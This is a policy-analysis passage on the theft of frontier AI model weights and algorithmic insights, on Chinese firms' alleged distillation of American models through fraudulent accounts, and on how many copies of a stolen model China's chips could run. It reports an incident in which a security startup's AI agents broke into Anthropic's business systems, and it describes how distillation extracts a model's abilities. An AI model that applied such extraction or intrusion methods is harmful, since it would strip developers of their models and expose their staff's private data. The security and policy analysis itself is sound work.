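No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft by anyone as of December 2025. Weights have leaked in other ways, and RAND knows of at least one case, or two on a looser count, in which the weights of a then-leading model leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

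The absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts interviewed by Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders typically stay hidden for years, and copying a file leaves the original in place. States have also broken into targets that invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program. But until recently a stolen model would have been of limited use for AI research, so states may not have tried very hard to steal one.

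Two incidents in October 2026 drew attention to the companies' defenses, though neither is known to have exposed weights. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

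The weights and the salary records should be on separate systems with different protections, so the break-in is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to reach. It shows that a small private team could quickly get into the systems around the weights, with AI doing much of the work. A state could do at least as much, and could use what it found in the messages to choose whom to recruit or which supplier to target.

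In the other incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the case is an example of the insider threat that RAND's experts agreed was a significant risk. But a recording device in a meeting room would pick up plans and ideas, which companies have to protect differently from files such as weights.

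### Ideas are harder to contain than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. A company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Some of the insights a rival would most want fit in a sentence, and Thiergart says one may take up only a couple of lines of code. Limits on outgoing data, one of the main defenses for a 10-terabyte weight file, do nothing to stop a secret that small from getting out.

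Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which insights can leak, and many have little to do with hacking. The experts they consulted thought methods exploiting people and careless procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. The paper's five security levels for insights match the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, but the main defense is compartmentalization, so that fewer and fewer people know the whole of any important method.

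The first two levels are good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a frontier company could also reach the third without becoming a different kind of organization. The fourth and fifth would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help. Protecting insights this way would burden a company more than protecting weights, because the rules would affect almost everyone who does research rather than a small group near the servers. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Protecting the insights would still require protecting the weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

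Stolen algorithmic insights are less useful than stolen weights to a state short of chips, because it would still have to do the training run itself. But if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, a state that learned two years' worth of improvements it would otherwise have missed could train an equally good model with about a ninth of the computation. The actual gain from espionage would be smaller, since companies publish some of their methods and rivals rediscover others.

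Stolen insights and stolen weights are most useful together. The weights give a state a working model at once, and later insights help it run more copies on the same chips or train the model further. In AI 2027, for example, a remaining spy passes the design of Agent-3 to DeepCent. A company that discovered the theft of its weights could tighten the limits on outgoing data within weeks, but would find it much harder to make sure that none of its researchers was still talking to the thief.

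## Copying models through their outputs, 2024 to 2026

If a developer sells access to a model, a state can get the model's abilities without breaking in. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and is on RAND's list of attacks. American agencies say Chinese companies have been distilling American models since at least late 2024. A state would gain less from stealing a model's weights if it had already got more of the model's abilities this way.

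### What distillation gives the imitator

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. In post-training, it first learns to imitate good worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then practices on problems through reinforcement learning. An imitator trains its own model in the same phases, but with help from a stronger one. It writes prompts about the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them word by word. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning behind them, so many American companies hide that reasoning. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, imitators also use American models to clean their training data and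 to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning.

A model's outputs give outsiders much less than its weights would. A developer that distills its own model can train the new one on the original's internal activity and on the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. Outsiders mostly see only the finished text, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

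The size of the imitator's model also matters. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into several smaller ones, whose scores appear in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 got 71.5 percent. An imitation with nearly as many active weights got 62 percent, one with about a fifth as many got 49 percent, and the smallest got 34 percent.

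The imitator still has to do most of the training itself. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems, and that these attempts must come from the model in training. Answers bought from Claude can't replace them. A thief with the weights could skip this work and run the model as soon as its engineers got it working. The thief would have all the model's abilities, including those nobody had thought to prompt for, and the developer could not cut off access. The thief could also distill a smaller, cheaper version with the same full access the developer has.

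Distillation has one advantage over stealing weights for a country short of chips. The developer's data centers generate the answers, so the imitator buys computing power along with the data, while a thief has to run the stolen model on its own chips.

### The 2026 accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for only 150,000, which Lambert considers too few to have mattered. He estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according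 to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, which promotes American technological leadership. SCSP cautions that all these counts come from Anthropic itself and that nobody has independently verified them.

On September 8, 2026, the US government added its own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber defense agency CISA. The agencies named six companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

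| Company (its own models) | American models it distilled, according to the agencies |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Several versions of Claude, GPT-4 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Several versions of Claude including Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, a Grok coding model |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude 4 and other versions, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, several versions of Gemini |
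| StepFun (Step 4) | Several versions of Claude 4, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, a weaker charge than directing them. They also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect the companies' effort but don't show how much they gained.

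Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the models it supposedly distilled to make R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5 has a similar problem. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made an earlier version of the claim in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also thinks Fable 5 likely had no effect on K3, because distilled answers are used near the start of post-training, with a long process still to follow. Older versions of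 Claude could still have contributed.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". In a reply published in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but spent much of its reply defending distillation as a common and neutral technique. It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

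Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests on to Claude and returning Claude's answers. It counted nearly 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, according to a Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours. At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

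### How much Chinese progress depends on it

CNAS thinks Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into something that didn't help them. It also cites a Chinese researcher who urged the country's AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and points out that China has few firms selling training data written by experts, which suggests that its developers get such data from American models. CNAS wants sanctions and tighter chip controls, and greater dependence would strengthen its case for the sanctions. It concedes that outsiders can't measure the gain, because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

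*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) was published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood thinks a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains this steady gap better than independent innovation would. He suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. But the gap would also be steady if the two countries' relative computing power had stayed about the same, which is Epoch AI's tentative explanation. SCSP, which also wants to protect the American lead, warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

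Epoch AI, which comes closest to giving a number, estimates that distillation lets a company approach the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. That probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold shortage, and in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Suppose the saving is threefold. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, as the estimates cited by Scher and Thiergart suggest, distillation would be worth about a year of algorithmic progress. Mahmood could then be right about the size of the lead, if Chinese companies had no other way to get similar data.

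Chinese developers probably do have other ways to train strong models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that American developers pay experts to write out solutions and that Chinese developers could do the same. They distill because it is much cheaper. The paper also argues that distilled answers mainly get a model started, and that the large gains come from a company's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Zyphra also distills other companies' models, so the researcher knows the technique well but has some reason to play down its importance. Lambert, who uses synthetic data in his own work, expects distillation to matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning.

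In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, a commentator who had visited most of the leading Chinese labs divides them into two groups. Independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are short of good data and more inclined to distill, whereas labs inside technology giants such as ByteDance can draw on data from the rest of the business. The commentator agrees with CNAS that China lacks an industry supplying expert data, but thinks it could build one fairly easily, which would make losing access to American models a temporary setback. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios argued distilled abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

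The skeptics have the stronger case that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, though it would probably slow for a while, and more at some companies than at others. But several-fold savings in compute are a large benefit to companies that can't buy enough chips, and a few months may be decisive if AI research is accelerating.

### What theft would add under a cap

How much a state gains by stealing a model's weights depends on how far the developer's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. Suppose a state's best model, helped by distillation, is six months behind the best American model on the market. If the American developer has nothing better, stealing that model gains the state six months. If the developer has an internal model a year ahead of the one it sells, stealing the internal model gains eighteen months. Distillation could supply at most the first six of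 those months, because the state's companies can't send prompts to a model that isn't on sale.

The gap between internal and public models matters even more when AI is speeding up research, as it does at OpenBrain in the scenario AI 2027. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 before the theft, so DeepCent cannot distill it.

When companies sell their best models soon after training them, copying a model through its outputs is a cheap and fairly good substitute for stealing its weights. Anthropic found that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The weights would still be worth having, because a thief would skip months of training and get the original model rather than a weaker imitation. But a state would have less reason to spend $1 billion on a top-priority operation to steal them. Epoch AI notes that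 companies could instead keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

A cap could widen or narrow the gap between internal and public models. If it restricted research compute and required companies to keep their strongest research models off the internet, outsiders could no longer distill those models, and stealing the weights would be the main way to get them. Isolating the models would therefore make theft harder but also more rewarding. If CNAS and Mahmood are right that China would fall behind without American models to learn from, the weights would be extremely valuable to it. If Lambert and the Zyphra researcher are right that China would keep advancing on its own, it would gain less from a theft.

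A waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would tend to narrow the gap. For 60 to 90 days, the developer could sell the new model but not use it to build a successor, while imitators could collect its answers from the first day. They could also use the model in their own work. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. If Chinese companies got access through fraudulent accounts, they could use the model for AI research while its developer waited. Stealing the weights would then add less, but mainly because outsiders would already be gaining so much from access to the model.

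A cap on total inference would do little to stop distillation, because it uses so little text. A company running 200,000 copies of a model at 100 tokens a second each would produce 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for the three campaigns, in less than six hours.

Those small amounts also mean that keeping a model internal protects it less, because an insider can still query it. The 4 billion tokens that are enough to distill R1 come to about 16 gigabytes of text, roughly a six-hundredth of a 10-terabyte weight file. Limits on outgoing data that would delay a theft of the weights by months would delay that text by only a few hours. The thief would still have to train a model on the text and would get only an imitation, but a company that isolated its research models would have to guard their answers as well as their weights.

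## How many copies of a stolen model China's data centers could run

Unlike an imitator, a thief has to supply the computing power that runs the model, so the amount of AI research a stolen model can do depends on the thief's chips:

copies = number of chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A chip that writes 1,000 tokens a second can run ten copies at 100 tokens a second each. Governments and analysts can estimate the number of chips from sales, customs records and satellite images. A chip's total output and the speed of each copy depend on the model, the hardware and the software, and each affects the other.

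### What limits a chip's output

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights it needs from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Chips therefore run many copies together, reading the weights once to work out the next token for every copy in the batch. A larger batch raises the chip's total output but makes each copy wait longer for its next token. The *InferenceX Articles* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, describe this trade-off between total output and the speed each user gets. Because total output falls when each copy runs faster, doubling the speed of each copy cuts the number of copies by more than half.

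The weights also have to fit in memory. A model stored in a 10-terabyte file, like Agent-3 in AI 2027, would need about 80 chips with 128 gigabytes each just to hold it. The chips need more memory for a record of the text each copy has processed so far.

Links between chips matter because one set of weights is spread over many chips, which have to exchange data constantly while running a group of copies. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which the weights are divided into many parts and each token uses only a few of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that the model chooses these parts again at every layer for every token, and that the chosen parts sit on different chips. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports up to five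 times better results at some settings from a rack of 72 tightly linked Nvidia chips than from similar chips in servers of eight.

Software can matter more than any of these factors. On the day DeepSeek released V4, an AMD chip ran the larger version, V4 Pro, at one or two tokens per second per user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised the same chip's output more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing generic code with routines written for the chip.

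### One hundred thousand accelerators

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for the system that ran its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. In 24 hours the system read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The system used an average of about 1,814 chips, all Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Its output was about 1,070 tokens per chip per second, counting the chips that only read prompts.

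Others have since reported higher speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports nearly 2,800 tokens per second for each H100 generating text, compared with 1,850 for DeepSeek's chips doing the same work. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, later reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200. DeepSeek's average is still a better guide to a whole data center's speed, because it comes from a day of real use and includes processing prompts.

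A cluster of 100,000 such chips would generate 107 million tokens a second. It could run 5.4 million copies at 20 tokens per second each, roughly the speed DeepSeek's users got. That speed is about 15 words a second, far faster than a person writes. At 100 tokens per second each, the cluster could run at most 1.1 million copies, and fewer in practice because faster copies need smaller batches.

A stolen frontier model would probably need more compute per token than V3. If it needed ten times as much, the same cluster could run 540,000 copies at the slower speed or at most 107,000 at the faster one. Ten times is a guess, but not an extreme one. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and takes up roughly a terabyte, so a 10-terabyte model would be about ten times as large. However, compute per token depends on how many weights each token uses, which can't be determined from file size.

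The number would be lower with China's own chips. The analyst Ryan Cunningham estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips running V4 Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 2,200 to 3,500 per chip per second. Most of these would be tokens the model reads rather than writes. If it wrote 22 percent of them, the share in DeepSeek's 2025 figures, each chip would write about 490 to 750 tokens a second.

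| 100,000 chips running | Tokens written per chip per second | Copies at 20 tokens per second | Copies at 100 tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 on Nvidia H800s | 1,070 | 5.4 million | 1.1 million |
| A model ten times costlier than V3, on H800s | 107 | 540,000 | 107,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on Ascends | 490–750 | 2.4–3.8 million | 490,000–750,000 |
| A model ten times costlier than V4 Pro, on Ascends | 49–75 | 240,000–380,000 | 49,000–75,000 |

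The Ascend figures would be too high for copies that read a lot, as research copies might when they work through long programs and experimental results. But even the lowest number in the table is tens of thousands of copies, each writing faster than a person and without breaks.

A cluster of this size already exists. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei operates about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Together these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

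### Running a foreign model on Huawei chips

The table's Ascend rows describe favorable conditions. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Ascend chips, and Huawei demonstrated support for it on the day of release, according to Shan and colleagues. Any code stolen with an American model would be written for other hardware. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its computing from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and both companies design their own chips. A thief might get code for chips that no Chinese data center has, or no code at all.

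Engineers would have to rebuild every operation the model uses in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming system. They would then have to split the weights across the chips and possibly convert them to another number format. The 910C can't calculate directly in FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses, so DeepSeek has converted its models to a different 8-bit format to run them on that chip. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8 and a 4-bit format.

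*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes this work on a small scale. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two versions of V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Huawei's software needed twelve corrections before both versions would start and give correct results. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to increase output. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed with errors that Yu couldn't trace, so a separate program checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One version worked best with about four streams of requests, and its total output fell with six or more.

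One of the faults corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. A thief would have to look for such faults, and Yu recommends comparing results step by step with a version known to be correct. The thief could do this by running the model on some of China's Nvidia chips, given working code for them. Without a working version, it would be hard to tell whether a copy of an unreleased model was damaged or the model was just less capable than expected.

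Yu got both versions working, and the one that also handles images matched or beat its reference scores on standard tests. Yu's evidence comes from one group of 16 chips, one generation of software and two models that use that software's least mature features, so a larger team with Huawei's help should do better. Huawei's paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes a system of 384 linked chips in which a typical group for generating tokens has 160. DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Ascend chips, according to a leaked transcript of its founder's conversation with investors in July 2026. Cunningham thinks a fleet of that size could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current demand from paying customers.

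In AI 2027, DeepCent adapts the stolen model to its chips in about a month. AMD's progress with V4 makes that timeline look reasonable for a first usable version, though AMD's engineers had the model's published design and help from an open-source community. A small Chinese team would probably need longer if it worked in secret and had to work out the model's design from the weights.

Huawei's next large system is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its Ascend 950DT chips and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei executive Eric Xu said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that it would have 1,152 terabytes of memory, enough for about 115 copies of a 10-terabyte set of weights if it stored nothing else. He also claimed 19.6 million tokens per second during inference but did not name the model. That would be about 2,400 tokens per second per chip, or enough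 for one SuperPoD to run 196,000 copies at 100 tokens per second each. The claimed rate is three to five times what Cunningham's estimate implies for V4 Pro, so Xu probably had in mind ideal conditions or a model that needs less compute.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and distant chips share links that may become congested. This may not matter much for inference, because a group of 160 chips running one copy of the model fits in three racks and has little reason to communicate with groups running other copies. A training run across all 8,192 chips would depend much more on the distant links.

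Huawei's Ascend chips are generally better suited to inference than to training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia B300 chip does the work of three to five Ascends in inference, but eight to ten in training a frontier model. Stealing weights would let China skip the training run and use its chips for inference, where they are less far behind Nvidia's. Many research experiments are themselves small training runs, though, so testing the copies' research ideas on these chips would be harder than generating them. Chinese engineers are also getting better at training on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds this technically plausible but puts the model well below the frontier.

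### Chinese and American compute

Estimates of China's stock of AI chips differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Epoch AI put China's share at about 10 percent of compute and 18 percent of chips. The United States had acquired 72 percent of the compute added since 2022, and 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

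ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's 2026 compute stock at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, based on what Chinese companies use. A separate count based on supply gave nearly the same result, and the two writers didn't share numbers until they had finished. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies about 2 million at the end of 2025. AI 2027's guess of 3 million for mid-2026 was therefore close.

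Chinese sources give both higher and lower figures. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) covers a speech in which Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the country's share of global computing capacity at 21 percent, against 46 percent for the United States. He was probably counting more than AI chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites figures released at a Chinese conference in 2025 that put the country's AI computing capacity that June at 788 exaflops. That would be only about 800,000 H100 equivalents.

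H100 equivalents are an imperfect measure of how many copies a group of chips could run, because they compare how fast chips do arithmetic, while inference often depends more on how fast they read memory. The Ascend 950DT counts as half an H100 but reads memory about as fast as one, so H100 equivalents may understate how many copies Huawei's chips could run. Huawei's weaker software, however, reduces the number of copies.

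New chips will widen the gap unless American policy changes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei will stay around four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total compute produced. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. On his most aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Epoch AI's figures suggest a much slower start, with about 320,000 of the chips that SuperPoDs use made in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs.

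*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates how American exports would change the balance of compute between the two countries. It assumes that American-designed chips would total 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and that buyers in the United States would get three-quarters of those not sent to China. If none reached China, it would have only the 167,000 it made itself, and the United States would add 31 times as much compute. With a poorly enforced ban, the American advantage would be 11- to 12-fold. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip with half the processing power of a B300, the advantage would fall below fourfold, and in the most aggressive export scenario China would come out slightly ahead.

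These estimates cover only the chips added in one year, so a 31-fold advantage in new compute is consistent with a roughly sevenfold advantage in total compute. IFP's assumption about Chinese production also looks low now. At 2.5 H100 equivalents per B300, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei alone is about twice IFP's figure for all of China. Using Epoch AI's estimate would roughly halve the 31-fold advantage.

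President Trump turned down B30A sales but in December 2025 approved the H200, an older Nvidia chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) had estimated that unlimited H200 exports would cut the American advantage from 21- to 49-fold to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported in 2026 that Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to operations abroad. The balance in 2026 is therefore closer to the scenarios without exports.

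### What the government could commandeer

Private and state-linked companies, not the central government, hold most of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its Chinese total doesn't mean government ownership, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger. But a government that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reasons to requisition chips, and the current five-year plan already calls for a single national network of computing facilities.

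The largest sites would be the easiest to use. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese data centers are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Taking over all three would give the government about 250,000 H100 equivalents, or 9 percent of a stock of 2.8 million. At DeepSeek's 2025 output rate, those chips could run about 270,000 copies, each producing 100 tokens per second, of a model that needs ten times as much compute to run as V3. The actual number would be somewhat lower because generating tokens at that higher speed reduces total output.

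The government could take more chips, but this would increasingly disrupt other users. China Telecom's research institute predicted that the country would use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026. Processing them would occupy about 640,000 H800s, under a quarter of the stock, if every chip matched DeepSeek's 2025 rate. The real share is surely higher, because few companies run models that efficiently, and Chinese companies also need chips for training and for recommending products and videos. The government could probably take a tenth of the stock without much disruption. In an emergency it might take half, enough to run 1.5 million copies, but that would set back the Chinese companies whose own models it was counting on.

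Cunningham says that China's several brands of AI chip can't easily work together on one tightly synchronized training run, but separate groups of chips can do separate inference jobs. So a government could run copies on Nvidia chips in one city and Ascend chips in another, once engineers had adapted the model to each type of chip.

Chinese companies also rent chips in overseas data centers, which has let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents this way, so the total may be smaller than the stock at home or several times larger. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues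 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips overseas entirely.

A state would be unlikely to run a stolen model on rented foreign chips, because the owner could discover it and shut it down. Rented chips help indirectly by letting Chinese companies do their ordinary work abroad, which frees up chips in China. If the new rule succeeds, that work will move back and compete with the stolen model for chips. The rule doesn't affect chips already in China, so the government could still commandeer as many as before, but losing them would hurt Chinese companies more.

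### When performance depends on inference

Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models think longer before they answer. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if most future gains come this way, weights will matter less and chips more. He considers a scenario in which training compute stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while developers use 100 times as much computation on each task. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and better algorithms and chips cut that cost about fourfold a year. The thief would still pay to run the model, which at large scale would cost far more than training it. Any given stock of chips could also do only 1 percent as many tasks at once as it could without the extra computation per task.

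This depends on where developers spend the extra computation. Ord also considers the case where they spend it during training. A developer could let a model think for a long time, train a new version to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The weights would then hold the benefit of that computation, and a thief would get all of it. Much of AI development since 2025 fits this description, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning. Weights have therefore kept more of their value than Ord's first scenario suggests, but a thief still needs chips to run the model.

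Heavy inference would greatly reduce the work a state could get from a stolen model, but the state could still do a lot of research with it. If the model needed as much computation per token as V3, the three largest Chinese sites could run about 2.7 million copies at 100 tokens per second. If each task took 100 times as much computation, they could do the work of 27,000 copies, which is still a very large research staff. The state could also concentrate its chips on a few important problems. Ord thinks extra inference helps most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and a good deal of AI research is programming.

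The model's owner would lose copies in the same proportion, so an American lead in chips would count for more. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. If American companies used a sevenfold lead in chips to run seven times as much inference on each task, that would be worth about four times the training compute. At the rate of growth in training compute that Ord cites, this is about a year of progress, and a thief couldn't get it by stealing the weights. The figure is rough, and Ord warns that such formulas hide large differences between tasks. The advantage would disappear if a cap stopped American companies from using their extra chips.

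A small actor is much worse off. Sixteen chips as productive as DeepSeek's could run about 170 copies of a V3-class model. If each task took 100 times as much computation, they could do the work of fewer than two copies. That wouldn't support a research program, though a criminal who wanted help with one task might be willing to wait. Sixteen chips also couldn't hold a 10-terabyte model in memory.

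## Caps on American labs alone, with China outside

China has not accepted any cap. If the United States capped only American labs, a Chinese project running a stolen model would need to hide the theft but not its compute use. Whether it then did more AI research than the labs it stole from would depend on how tight the cap was and how many chips China gave the project.

*How to pace the US frontier* sets out four tentative options for what such a law might require. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, published it in August 2026, a week after frontier lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*.

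### Four ways to slow the American labs

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. The group considers this a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

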